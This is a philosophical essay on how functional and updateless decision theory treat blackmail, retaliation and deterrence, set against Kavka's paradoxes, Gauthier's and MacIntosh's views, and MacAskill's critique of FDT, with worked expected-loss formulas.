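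A blackmailer might also bind himself to carry out his threat. *The Blackmail Equation*, a forum post presenting a model of Yudkowsky's, describes a baron who wants a countess to pay him to keep their affair secret. If the affair comes out, each of them loses 100. If she pays, she gives him 10. The baron compares four rules for responding to her, assuming that she will know which one he has chosen and treat it as fixed.

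| The baron's rule | The countess's best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Never reveal | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

He chooses the last rule, and she pays. How much revealing the affair would hurt him doesn't matter, because he doesn't expect to do it. His plan depends on her having no influence over which rule he adopts. If he expected her to refuse to pay whatever rule he chose, the last one would bring him −100, and he would do better to keep quiet.

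An FDT countess therefore needs to know why the baron bound himself. If he swore long ago to expose any lover who didn't pay, and would have sworn it whatever he expected people to do, refusing only makes her lose 100 instead of 10, so she should pay. If he bound himself because he foresaw that she would yield, a policy of refusing would have stopped him, so she should refuse. In that case r and s are the chances that he binds himself.

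A reader of the post proposed a similar rule, under which the victim gives in only to a blackmailer who would have threatened even someone certain to refuse, and only if nobody deliberately made him that way. The second condition is meant to stop people from turning themselves into stubborn blackmailers to exploit the exception. It is hard to apply because the countess has to learn the baron's history, and he has an incentive to lie about it. Another reader answered that whoever commits first wins, which raises the question of what happens when each party can predict the other.

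### Refusing and striking back

An agent who refuses to pay allows a harm that someone else has threatened, while an agent who retaliates causes a new harm. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the countess has a brother who threatens to shoot the baron if he blackmails her. If the baron does so anyway and the countess refuses to pay, her affair becomes public. If her brother then shoots the baron, he causes a death without restoring her reputation.

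This difference matters to an FDT agent only through its effect on the payoffs. Once she has the letter, refusing leaves her $999,000 worse off than paying, and after an attack, striking back leaves her 50 worse off than doing nothing. In both cases, she compares the policy's occasional losses with its effect on what the other party does. But the alternative to refusing is meeting the demand, while the alternative to retaliating is putting up with the attacks, so the two policies need separate calculations.

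The moral difference is larger. Kavka's worry that a reprisal may hurt innocent people applies to a refusal only when the threatened harm would fall on others, as when a kidnapper demands a ransom. Even then, the kidnapper does the harm. A retaliator also resembles a blackmailer, because both have to convince someone that they will carry out a threat even though doing so would leave them worse off. Ellsberg counts both blackmail and deterrence as coercion, the use of threats to influence someone else's choice.

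Refusing blackmail can also be an act of retaliation. In a case Schwarz discusses, the victim can refuse to pay and expose the blackmailer, but his own secret will then come out too. FDT recommends exposing her if a policy of doing so would have deterred her. Schwarz thinks the victim should pay once she has made her demand.

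## When do these theories recommend revenge?

Functional and updateless decision theory recommend retaliating after an attack in some circumstances, even though striking back only adds to the victim's losses. Unlike a blackmail victim, who can refuse to pay, someone who has already been attacked has nothing left to refuse. The calculation below applies the theories' general rules to retaliation and does not come from Yudkowsky, Soares or Dai.

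### The condition for striking back

Suppose an attack costs the victim L and retaliating costs her a further C. Let r be the chance of an attack if she would retaliate, and n the chance of an attack if she wouldn't. Her expected losses are

Would retaliate: r × (L + C)

Would not retaliate: n × L

so retaliation is the better policy when

r(L + C) < nL

FDT and UDT agents make this comparison even after the attack, because they still count the worlds in which the would-be attacker foresaw a reprisal and stayed away. CDT and EDT agents would use it only to decide whether to bind themselves to retaliate before any attack.

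In the example from the start, L is 100 and C is 50, so r must be less than two thirds of n. This means a policy of retaliating has to cut the chance of attack by more than a third. If she would face a 60% chance of attack with a policy of not retaliating, her chance with a policy of retaliating must be below 40%.

Suppose the attacker strikes exactly when he predicts that she won't retaliate, and he is equally accurate about both kinds of victim. If q is his accuracy, r is 1 − q and n is q. Retaliation is the better policy when

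(1 − q) × 150 < q × 100

which means that his forecasts must be right more than 60% of the time.

| Attacker's accuracy | Expected loss if she would retaliate | Expected loss if she wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 50 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | 15 | 90 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 99 |

The more retaliating would harm the victim, the more accurately the attacker must predict the victim's response for these theories to recommend revenge. If retaliating harms the victim as much as the attack did, the attacker must be right more than two thirds of the time. If it does nine times as much harm, he must be right more than about 91% of the time.

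The harm a reprisal does to the attacker affects the victim's expected loss only because the prospect of it may deter him, so the harshest reprisal is not always the best one to be known for. Suppose an attack causes the victim a loss of 100. A policy of harsh retaliation would add 50 to that loss and leave a 30% chance of attack, while a milder policy would add 10 and leave a 40% chance. Her expected loss is 45 under the harsh policy and 44 under the mild one, so she should prefer the mild one even though it makes an attack more likely.

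### Attackers whom no threat would have stopped

If the attacker's choice doesn't depend on any forecast of the victim, r equals n. The condition then reduces to L + C < L, which is false whenever retaliating costs anything. He may have picked her house at random, or lashed out in a rage, or mistaken her for somebody else. FDT and UDT then agree with CDT and EDT that she should let the attack pass. (How well ordinary people, who can't simulate one another, can forecast revenge is a further question.)

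Often she won't know which kind of attacker she has met. Suppose a fraction f of her potential attackers would attack whatever they expected, and the others predict perfectly and attack only victims who won't retaliate. Then r is f and n is 1, so retaliation is the better policy when f is less than two thirds. This limit is far higher than the one in a thousand for mechanical blackmail, because the retaliator risks only an extra 50 to save 100.

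This policy has the uncomfortable result that she retaliates only against people whom no threat could have stopped, because the perfect predictors never attack a victim who would retaliate. She can work this out when she is attacked, but as with blackmailers, she can safely spare only those she recognises by a sign that predictors can't imitate.

When the attacker is a fallible predictor, an agent's reprisals also hit people who wrongly expected her not to retaliate. The reprisal does not deter the person it harms in either case.

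### A promise costs its maker when it works

The rescued hitchhiker who pays the driver has still benefited from being trustworthy, because he would almost certainly have left her to die if she weren't.

The victim who strikes back has lost 150. If she had never been a retaliator, she would have lost at most 100. Her policy was meant to prevent the attack, but it failed, and following it added 50 to her loss.

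Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates the difference with two stories about farmers. In the first, which he adapts from Hume, my crops will be ready next week and yours a week later. We would each do better harvesting together than alone. You will help me only if you expect me to help you afterwards, and you can tell whether I am sincere. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me I will gain nothing by returning the favour. Even if I return it, I end up better off than if we had each worked alone.

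In the second story, we share a lane to the public road and have been maintaining it together. You propose to stop, because you know that I need the lane and would maintain it alone. I threaten to let it fall into disrepair. If you stop anyway and I carry out the threat, I have no usable lane, which is worse for me than doing all the work.

In the first story I give an assurance, which I have to keep only if you have already done what I wanted. In the second I make a threat, which I have to carry out only if you haven't. Gauthier uses this contrast to argue that a rational agent can sincerely offer assurances but normally can't make sincere threats, though ten years earlier he had defended both.

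### Kavka's three paradoxes

Gauthier joined a debate that began in 1978, when Kavka raised a moral puzzle about deterrence. Kavka's main example is a nation that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation can prevent a nuclear attack by its rival. The nation can't bluff, because spies or leaks would reveal the bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might leave enough fallout to end the human race.

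Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation and defines it by four conditions. To prevent a terrible and unjust offence, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people. This intention would very likely deter the offence. The threatened reprisal would do about as much harm as the offence, or less. And the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the reprisal.

The first paradox is that it is right for such a defender to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thinks the principle seems obvious because the main effect of an intention is usually the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also changes what the opponent does, and if it succeeds, the intended act never takes place. The defender may not want to retaliate at all, but only to have the intention.

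In the second paradox, a rational and morally good defender can't form the intention to retaliate, however useful it would be. Kavka calls him "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". The defender knows he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a rational person's intentions follow his view of his reasons, so pledging to retaliate wouldn't give him the intention.

The third paradox follows from the first two. If the defender should intend to retaliate but can't form that intention while he remains good, he should try to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education that leaves him caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. A defender who lacks the will to retaliate can hand control to a machine, to a vengeful subordinate or, Kavka adds, to a changed version of himself. By the same reasoning, a nation that is already vengeful enough to deter its enemies should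 avoid moral improvement.

### Gauthier's first answer

In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs Gauthier's argument, from a 1984 paper, that retaliating would be rational. Suppose a nation wants only to minimize total harm. Intending to retaliate serves that aim best, so forming that intention is rational. Nobody can rationally intend to do something they know will be irrational, so carrying out the intention must be rational too.

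As MacIntosh says, this looks like a bad argument. It would be useful for retaliation to be rational, but that doesn't make it rational. One could just as well argue in reverse that because retaliating is irrational, the nation can't rationally intend it.

Gauthier defended retaliation with a different account of rational action. An ordinary maximiser looks for the best act on each occasion, whereas Gauthier's agent first adopts the best disposition to have, and her acts are rational if they express it. If she has adopted a disposition to retaliate, an attack doesn't make retaliation irrational unless her circumstances differ from those she considered when she adopted it. She had already allowed for the possibility that deterrence would fail.

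Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), thinks it can be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to fulfil it. Gauthier had called this position inconsistent, but Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so he can approve of one and condemn the other. Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), is closer to Gauthier. He holds that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

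FDT and UDT imply, as Gauthier's earlier work did, that a victim should retaliate if retaliation was the better policy before the attack. But their verdict doesn't depend on her intentions. In Gauthier's account, the reprisal is rational only because she adopted a disposition to retaliate before the attack. An FDT agent should strike back if the attacker's forecast depended on what her decision procedure would return, even if she had never threatened anybody or considered the question before the attack.

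FDT therefore also rules out Lewis's separate verdicts on the policy of retaliating and the act itself. If someone's decision procedure returns "let it pass" after an attack, a good predictor will expect her to let it pass, so she can't get the benefit of the policy and then judge the act on its own.

### Choosing again after the attack

The philosopher Mark Vorobej accepted Gauthier's claim that a rational disposition makes the acts it produces rational, but used it to argue against him. Before the attack, the victim's best disposition is to retaliate if attacked. Once the attack has happened, deterrence has failed and a reprisal can only do further harm, so her best disposition is not to retaliate. By Gauthier's own test, she should then change her disposition and not strike back. If she can foresee this, she can't sincerely intend to retaliate even before the attack.

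Gauthier could answer that the agent has already taken the possible failure of deterrence into account, so reconsidering would count it twice. MacIntosh disagrees because the two calculations have different inputs. When the agent first chose her disposition, deterrence and retaliation were both possible consequences of it. Now deterrence is impossible, and retaliation is certain unless she changes her mind.

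MacIntosh also considers treating the disposition as a mechanism that she can't switch off, like a doomsday machine inside her head. It might be rational for her to install one, but when it goes off, she isn't choosing to retaliate. He compares her to someone who puts a slow poison in a guest's soup, repents once the guest has eaten it, and has no antidote. The poisoner killed his guest freely, but he made that choice when he poisoned the soup, not after the meal.

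The objection assumes that the victim ranks her dispositions again using what she now knows, which UDT forbids. Under FDT, if she abandons her retaliatory disposition after an attack, her procedure returns "let it pass" in that situation. The attacker was forecasting what her procedure would return, so changing her mind isn't a third option beside the two in the formula. She would be a victim who doesn't retaliate, with an expected loss of nL.

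MacIntosh asked for a reason, other than wishful thinking, why the earlier disposition should govern the later choice. FDT gives a better reason than consistency with one's past intentions, but that reason works only for someone who accepts that the victim should treat the forecast as varying with her choice. Vorobej's victim treats the forecast as fixed, and FDT by itself doesn't show that she is mistaken.

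### Gauthier changes his mind

In 1994, Gauthier withdrew his defence of carrying out failed threats. An agent makes a threat because she thinks it is her best course of action. If the threat fails, she learns that she would have done better not to make it, even if her estimate of the odds was perfectly reasonable. She learns nothing like this when an assurance succeeds. If she carries out the failed threat anyway, she disregards what she has learned.

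He therefore adds the condition that an agent should act on a commitment only if she expects to end up better off by doing so than if she had never made one. Returning a neighbour's help meets this condition, but leaving the lane in disrepair doesn't. Since a rational agent can't sincerely intend what she expects to be irrational, she can't threaten to leave the lane in disrepair either.

Gauthier still goes much further than CDT. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting damage, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Gauthier thinks you should drink it, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. FDT agrees, provided that the scholar's reading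 of your intention depends on what you would do in the morning.

The new condition also rules out some profitable assurances. Gauthier imagines that chance will decide how much I gain if you help me and I help you in return. With probability 0.8 the exchange leaves me with 8, and otherwise it leaves me with 0. Without your help I get 5. Being committed to helping you whatever happens is worth

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

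so I would like to make that commitment. But if I am unlucky, keeping it leaves me with 0, when I could have had 5 by never making it, and Gauthier's condition tells me to break my word. If you foresee this, you expect only 8 from helping me and will prefer the 9 you get on your own. We both lose.

An FDT agent keeps her word even when she is unlucky, because her procedure's output in the unlucky case affects whether her neighbour helps her in the first place. FDT and the later Gauthier therefore disagree whenever a commitment was a good bet that has since lost. This can happen with promises as well as threats, although a threat that the agent has to carry out is always a bet that has lost.

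Gauthier softens his conclusion by allowing retaliation as part of a general policy. Retaliating against one competitor's price cut may lose a firm money, even after counting the effect on its reputation. On his view, the firm should still retaliate if its policy has deterred enough other price cuts to leave it better off than it would have been without the policy.

The attack example extends in the same way. Suppose a victim expects to meet 100 possible attackers, each with a 10% chance of attacking if she would retaliate and a 50% chance if she wouldn't. She expects to lose 10 × 150 = 1,500 as a retaliator and 50 × 100 = 5,000 otherwise. Gauthier would now tell her to retaliate, since her policy has prevented far more losses than it has caused. If she meets only one attacker in her life and he strikes, Gauthier would tell her not to retaliate. FDT still recommends retaliation, because her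 expected loss was 15 as a retaliator and 50 otherwise, even though no other encounters have made up for what she loses by retaliating.

### Becoming someone who wants revenge

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier was wrong to change his mind. Gauthier's later theory protects an agent from the unlikely disaster of having to carry out her threat, but exposes her to an attack that is almost certain if she doesn't threaten. That seems a poor choice for someone who wants her life to go well.

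MacIntosh also doubts that the difference between promises and threats is fundamental. An agent who keeps a promise gives up an advantage she could take at that moment, and so does an agent who retaliates. The promiser is still better off than if she had never promised, but MacIntosh asks why this should decide the matter when the chance of having to carry out the threat is small and the expected benefit of making it is large.

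His more technical objection is that the 1994 theory gives conflicting advice. An agent facing a likely attack could arrange for someone to brainwash her into wanting revenge. Under the theory, she should do this because her life will probably go much worse if she doesn't, but she also shouldn't, because it would give her an intention that the theory condemns. Gauthier might reply that the brainwashing makes her a different kind of agent and that the theory condemns only intentions formed without brainwashing. But then a rational agent who wants to deter attacks has to get someone to tamper with her mind, which Gauthier had set out to avoid.

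MacIntosh's own solution, proposed in 1991, is that she should change what she wants. She originally wants as little harm as possible. She can best satisfy this preference by replacing it with a new one, which is to minimise harm unless somebody attacks and, if somebody does, to retaliate above all else. An enemy who can see this new preference will expect her to act on it. If he attacks anyway, she can retaliate as an ordinary maximiser, because retaliation is now what she most wants. She also has no reason to change back, since she no longer cares about the harm a reprisal would do.

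Lewis had considered a similar idea and found it unconvincing, because retaliating would satisfy an implanted desire to retaliate but still wouldn't serve the agent's desires as a whole. MacIntosh answers that the agent must revise her whole preference ranking, not just add one desire to it. This meets the objection, but few people could make such a change at will.

A causal decision theorist can accept the proposal without giving up anything. Changing her preferences before the attacker makes his forecast is a precommitment, and like other precommitments it requires her to anticipate the attack. She should make the change when r(L + C) < nL, with L and C measured by her original values. An FDT agent keeps her old preferences and retaliates even though she still hates doing so, which can be seen as either convenient or strange.

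An FDT agent does not take revenge if she learns from a reliable sign that her attacker would have struck whatever she was like. But MacIntosh's agent wants revenge on anyone who attacks her, unless she built this exception into her new preferences.

### Threats of disaster

Gauthier's policies can't justify what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would require the agent to bring utter disaster on herself if it failed. If the threat does fail, she will lose more by carrying it out than she has gained, or could expect to gain, from her whole policy of making threats. She would then do better to hold back, so she can't sincerely make the threat, even though the probability of failure may be so low that it looks like an excellent bet.

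The formula treats such threats as it treats any others. Keep L at 100 and let the reprisal cost the victim a further 9,900, so that an attack followed by retaliation costs her 10,000. Suppose the chance of attack is 50% if she wouldn't retaliate and 0.1% if she would. Her expected losses are

Would retaliate: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10

Would not retaliate: 0.5 × 100 = 50

FDT and UDT therefore recommend that, if attacked, she retaliate by destroying 99 times as much as the attacker took from her. Gauthier's later theory would forbid this even if she expected to meet 100 such attackers, because her policy could have been expected to save her at most 5,000.

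For any given r and n, the formula itself sets a limit on C above which retaliation is no longer the better policy. With these chances, the limit is 49,900. It disappears only if the threat is certain to deter, in which case she never has to carry it out.

When C is very large, the recommendation depends on small differences in r. If the chance of attack on a retaliator is 1% instead of 0.1%, her expected loss as a retaliator rises from 10 to 100 and she should not retaliate. Nobody can estimate the chance of a nuclear attack that precisely. A victim who has just suffered one has some reason to think she had underestimated it. A poor prior is perhaps most dangerous here, because a strictly updateless agent follows the policy her original estimate supports, even if she now thinks that estimate was ten times too low.

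In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny denies that a country devastated by a nuclear attack would serve even its own interests by striking back. A proponent of FDT can accept this as a claim about what would happen after the attack, but would dispute that the country should decide by comparing only the outcomes from that point on.

### Harming people for the sake of a policy

So far L and C have measured only the victim's losses. A decent person would also count harm to other people against retaliating, but Kavka's nuclear case shows that this may not be enough to prevent the worst results.

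Suppose that an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million, most of them innocent. The defender cares about everyone equally. If she would retaliate, the chance of attack is 1%, and if she wouldn't, it is 20%. The expected number of deaths is then

Would retaliate: 0.01 × 200 million = 2 million

Would not retaliate: 0.2 × 100 million = 20 million

An FDT agent with these values should retaliate. She launches her missiles even after her country is gone and nobody is left to protect, even though she gives full weight to every death they would cause.

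She escapes Kavka's paradox by denying his fourth condition, that the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka bases this condition on the harm that a reprisal would do. She thinks those reasons are not conclusive, because they leave out the attacks that her readiness to retaliate would probably have prevented. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the theory, at least as a guide to what is morally permissible. MacIntosh reports that critics had already made this kind of objection to Gauthier's first theory, citing the monstrousness of nuclear retaliation.

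In FDT's defence, it ranks acts by an agent's preferences and leaves open which acts morality allows. Someone who believes she must never deliberately kill innocent people can remove the launch from her options before she calculates. But she then loses the deterrent too, and in this example the chance of attack rises from 1% to 20%. Kavka argues that she can avoid that loss, because even a strict prohibition on killing the innocent need not forbid forming an intention that carries only a small risk of leading her to do it. Under FDT she can't use this distinction, since a good predictor will know if she isn't going to act on the intention.

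Who suffers the reprisal matters too. Lewis, writing during the Cold War, points out that American missiles would mostly have killed victims of the Soviet government who obeyed it out of fear. He has some sympathy for vengefulness, which he thinks is inseparable from loyalty to one's own people, but none for vengeance on people who aren't one's enemies. The formula gives bystanders no special protection. If an attacker fears for his children more than for himself, threatening them may reduce r further for the same loss to the victim, and the formula will favour the threat unless the victim's values rule it out.

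The objection is weaker when a reprisal harms only a guilty attacker. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, holds that inflicting a previously prohibited harm can sometimes become permissible once the threat of it has failed. But an attacker's guilt doesn't determine whether threats can deter him. An FDT victim will spare a cruel attacker if she knows that he chose her at random, because no policy of hers would have stopped him. She may strike back at a confused and much less guilty attacker because she can't tell him apart from someone who predicted how she would respond.

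## Does it matter how the other party predicts you?

A driver, a blackmailer or an attacker might predict what someone will do by simulating her reasoning, studying her past behaviour or going by her accent. Even if these methods are equally accurate, under FDT they don't all give her the same reason to keep a promise or carry out a threat.

Suppose half of the hitchhikers in the desert are Scottish and half are English. In the city, 90% of the Scots would pay, but only 10% of the English would. A driver rescues every Scot and no English hitchhikers, so he rescues 90% of the payers and 10% of the non-payers. He would rescue a Scot whether or not she was going to pay, so a Scottish FDT agent who knows how he chooses keeps her $1,000. Using 90% and 10% as r and s in the formula for the hitchhiker would wrongly make paying look much better than not paying.

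A hitchhiker who follows FDT needs to know how likely the driver would be to rescue her if her decision procedure returned "pay", and how likely if it returned "refuse". These probabilities match the rescue rates among payers and non-payers only if the driver's forecast depends on what her procedure returns.

### Predictors who know little about the agent

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes several ways to predict an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem without modelling her reasoning. The predictor might know that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, or might have seen how she acted in the past. Or the predictor might have painted the $1,000 box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. The predictor only needs to do better than chance. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like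 these, so FDT, on its most natural reading, recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, even though the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

A defender of FDT can accept this result. If the predictor bases its prediction only on nationality, an English agent has no chance of getting the million, and she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. An EDT agent who knows her nationality also takes both boxes, because her choice gives her no further evidence about what the predictor did.

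EDT disagrees with CDT and FDT when the predictor relies on a trait the agent can't observe. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 reply to MacAskill and other critics, considers a predictor who checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. An EDT agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene takes one box, because doing so is evidence that she lacks it. CDT and FDT agents take both boxes and hope they don't have the gene.

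MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. He has a point, because the usual story says only that the predictor is nearly always right. One-boxers also tend to end up richer when the predictor relies on their genes. So someone who two-boxes in the gene case can't defend one-boxing elsewhere just by pointing out that one-boxers usually get the million. She has to argue that the prediction depends on her decision procedure, and that this dependence gives her a reason to one-box.

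The predictor who has seen how she acted before is harder to classify, because he has observed what her procedure returned only on other inputs. If she imagines it returning "both boxes" today, she may also need to imagine that it returned "both boxes" in the similar problems he watched. In that case her record would have been different, and he would have predicted two-boxing. FDT doesn't determine whether she should imagine this, because it has a separate node for what the procedure returns on each input and no rule for deciding how those nodes are connected.

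### Dependence as a matter of degree

Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, suggests in the comments on MacAskill's article that even a prediction based on nationality might depend slightly on the agent's choice. Suppose she is one of the 10% of Scots who two-box partly because of a fairy tale they grew up with. If she imagines her procedure returning "one box", she should perhaps imagine the others in that group one-boxing too. If the predictor goes by what most Scots do, this would change his prediction only if it gave one-boxers a majority, for example by raising their share from 45% to 55% rather than from 20% to 30%.

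A defender of FDT can apply this idea generally by giving dependence a weight. Let w be the probability that the prediction follows the output of the agent's procedure, and suppose that otherwise it would be the same whatever that output was. One-boxing is then worth more than two-boxing by

w × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so she should one-box if w is above 0.1%. Retaliation requires a much higher weight. In the example where an attack costs the victim 100 and striking back costs another 50, suppose an attacker whose forecast doesn't follow her policy attacks half the time. She should retaliate only if w is above 20%. (These thresholds correspond to the accuracies of 50.05% and 60% given earlier.)

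Weights also help with MacAskill's second objection, that FDT makes the rational choice depend on trivial physical differences. He imagines a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, that inclines people to one-box and also causes money to be in their boxes. An FDT agent takes both boxes, because the condition doesn't depend on her decision procedure. Now suppose another person inspects the condition and puts money in the boxes of those it will make one-box. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to switch to one-boxing, since someone is now making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that adding this person should matter so much.

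A MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replies in the comments that the detour doesn't change the graph in a relevant way. The condition is still upstream of her decision, and the person who inspects it learns nothing that depends on her procedure, so FDT recommends taking both boxes in both cases. This reply seems right, and it shows that under FDT a forecast can be as irrelevant to the decision as a lesion.

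It doesn't help with another series of cases, in which MacAskill gradually makes the physical condition itself more complicated until it amounts to a predictor. At some point a tiny change must make an FDT agent switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. Several readers reply that any theory that picks the best option has such switches. Someone choosing between two hotels changes her mind when the price of one rises slightly above the price of the other. As w rises from 0 to 1, the advantage of one-boxing rises smoothly from −$1,000 to $999,000, and only the recommended act changes abruptly, at the point where the two options are equally good.

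The reply works if w is the agent's uncertainty about whether the predictor is modelling her. But MacAskill could tell her exactly how the physical condition works at each step in the series. She would then be certain about the mechanism but would still have to decide how far its output depends on hers. FDT has no way to measure that dependence, so its supporters can answer the charge of arbitrariness only by assuming a measure that nobody has yet supplied.

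*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice can switch more than once as the predictor's method changes. Against a predictor who relies on her nationality, the agent takes both boxes. She usually does the same against a perceptive person, because his instincts are too limited to distinguish someone who will one-box from someone who only wants him to think she will. Against a predictor who simulates her, she takes one box. If she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality.

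According to the article, the Scots would do best if they started two-boxing while the nationality predictor still expected them to one-box, but this would work only until he checked his records.

### When are two systems running the same procedure?

MacAskill's third objection is about what it means for a predictor to run the agent's procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign marks negative numbers there, as it does here, the foreign machine calculates the negative of each answer, so the two machines compute different functions. But if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers instead, both machines compute the same function in different notation.

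Because the wiring is the same on either interpretation, MacAskill concludes that nothing in the machines themselves settles which function they compute. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation, so FDT would recommend one-boxing on one interpretation of the simulation's symbols and two-boxing on another.

One answer is that the agent doesn't need the two systems to be the same, only for there to be a reliable translation between them. As a reader of MacAskill's article says, it makes no difference if the simulation returns "deux boîtes" when she would say "two boxes". *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes this precise. Let f be the agent's procedure, g the process in the predictor, and φ a reversible translation of inputs and outputs. The two are equivalent if

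g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

This means that translating g's input into the agent's terms, running f on it and translating the result back always gives g's output. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and adds or removes a minus sign in the outputs. The translation can also be partial. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, each copy only needs to know that either both will cooperate or both will defect.

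But translations may be too easy to find. MacAskill points out that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, because its states can be matched to the steps of a calculation in many ways. Some process underlying the American economy might happen to match the agent's procedure. She would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined taking two boxes.

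The pragmatic version of FDT avoids this by counting only translations that the agent can find, test and use. The agent begins with the act CDT recommends and its expected utility. She then looks for processes that seem to match her own. For each one, she works out which policy would be best if the process followed hers, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. She adopts the best of these policies if it has higher expected utility than the CDT act, and otherwise follows CDT. She can test a match by comparing code, by running both processes on many inputs to see whether they diverge, or by putting a supposed predictor through randomised trials. Nobody has found a usable match between a person's brain and the economy, so she can ignore that possibility.

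This method gives definite advice in many cases where the original theory does not, but it has drawbacks. Two agents in the same situation could be right to choose differently because one is better at finding matches. By the article's own account, the method also fails against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing her second-best option.

The randomised trials wouldn't persuade a causal decision theorist either. Suppose an experimenter picks people at random and talks them into one-boxing before the predictor examines them. If the predictor's predictions change accordingly, he is responding to people's dispositions rather than their genes. But a causal decision theorist already accepts that dispositions can cause predictions. The trial doesn't show that someone standing in front of the boxes has a reason to leave one behind.

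### What else changes if a function returns something else?

Even when a predictor clearly runs the agent's procedure, the agent still has to reason from a counterpossible, supposing that the procedure returns an output that it doesn't return. MacAskill asks what the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would be like. Either all of mathematics would be different, and the laws of nature with it, or every statement would be true, because everything follows from a contradiction. He imagines a world without atoms, where nothing has value. An FDT agent who had to compare such worlds would have no reason to prefer one box to two.

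Yudkowsky and Soares compare her hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. She makes them by changing some variables in her model and leaving the others alone, so she doesn't have to imagine a whole world, and no atoms have to move. But she still has to know which variables to change, and they call the lack of a satisfactory account of this the "main drawback" of their theory compared with CDT.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that this drawback leaves FDT with almost no content. A predictor is unlikely to run exactly the same algorithm as the agent, and probably uses a different one that reliably predicts what she does. Bentham's Bulldog sees no fact about whether the predictor's output would also change if the agent's algorithm returned something it cannot return. He therefore thinks FDT gives no advice, even in Newcomb's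 problem, unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of FDT written in reply, leaves this objection for others to answer.

Demski concedes in his comments on MacAskill's article that the difficulty would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it, but he doubts any can. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The robot would probably find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent. EDT has trouble too, because an agent that can prove what it will do would have to condition on doing something else.

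Demski also argued that causal counterfactuals must be mathematical ones, since physics is mathematical. Another reader objected that one can take the equations for a physical system, alter its state by hand and calculate what follows, without supposing anything false about mathematics, and Demski withdrew the argument. CDT is therefore in a better position than FDT on this point, though not a perfect one, since altering a state by hand may break a physical law.

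People do sometimes reason usefully from impossible suppositions. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post gives the example of testing whether a large number is prime. The test uses other numbers, some of which would show that the large number is composite if it were. If none of them does, the large number is probably prime. Calculating that probability requires estimating how often the test would fail if the number were composite, which is impossible if the number is in fact prime.

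The example shows that impossible suppositions can help someone who is uncertain about a mathematical fact. An FDT agent is uncertain about her own output in much the same way. But a mathematician who runs the test is looking for evidence about the number and can't control whether it is prime. If the agent reasons as he does, she treats her output as evidence too.

### Conditional probabilities

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of their theory that does this. The agent chooses the act a that maximises

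E(V | FDT(P, x) = a)

so she asks how much utility to expect on learning that her procedure returns a. She no longer needs a graph of what depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares set this version aside because nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work when the logical statement after the bar is false.

Conditional probabilities are most useful when two agents are similar but not identical. Suppose two programs both try to follow FDT in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but neither can do the full calculation and they take different shortcuts. Strictly speaking, they run different functions, each with its own node. A program that intervenes on its own node leaves the other's choice unchanged, so it defects, as a CDT agent would.

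With $1,000,000 each for cooperating and $1,000 to gain by defecting, she would have reason to cooperate if there were more than a 0.1% chance that they were running exactly the same function as her. But there are so many possible shortcuts that the real chance could be lower.

If she uses conditional probabilities, an exact match is unnecessary. Let m be the probability that the other agent chooses as she does, given either choice. Her expected winnings are

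Cooperate: m × $1,000,000

Defect: m × $1,000 + (1 − m) × $1,001,000

and she cooperates if m is above 50.05%.

The drawback is that every correlation now counts. Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT repaired in this way is just updateless EDT. If the agent learned that her procedure returned "one box", she would think she was more likely to have a favourable gene, so she takes one box against the gene predictor. For the same reason, she refuses to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Her defenders could say that an agent who understands her own procedure learns nothing more about her genes from its output, but this is the tickle defence again, which also leads to two-boxing against ordinary predictors.

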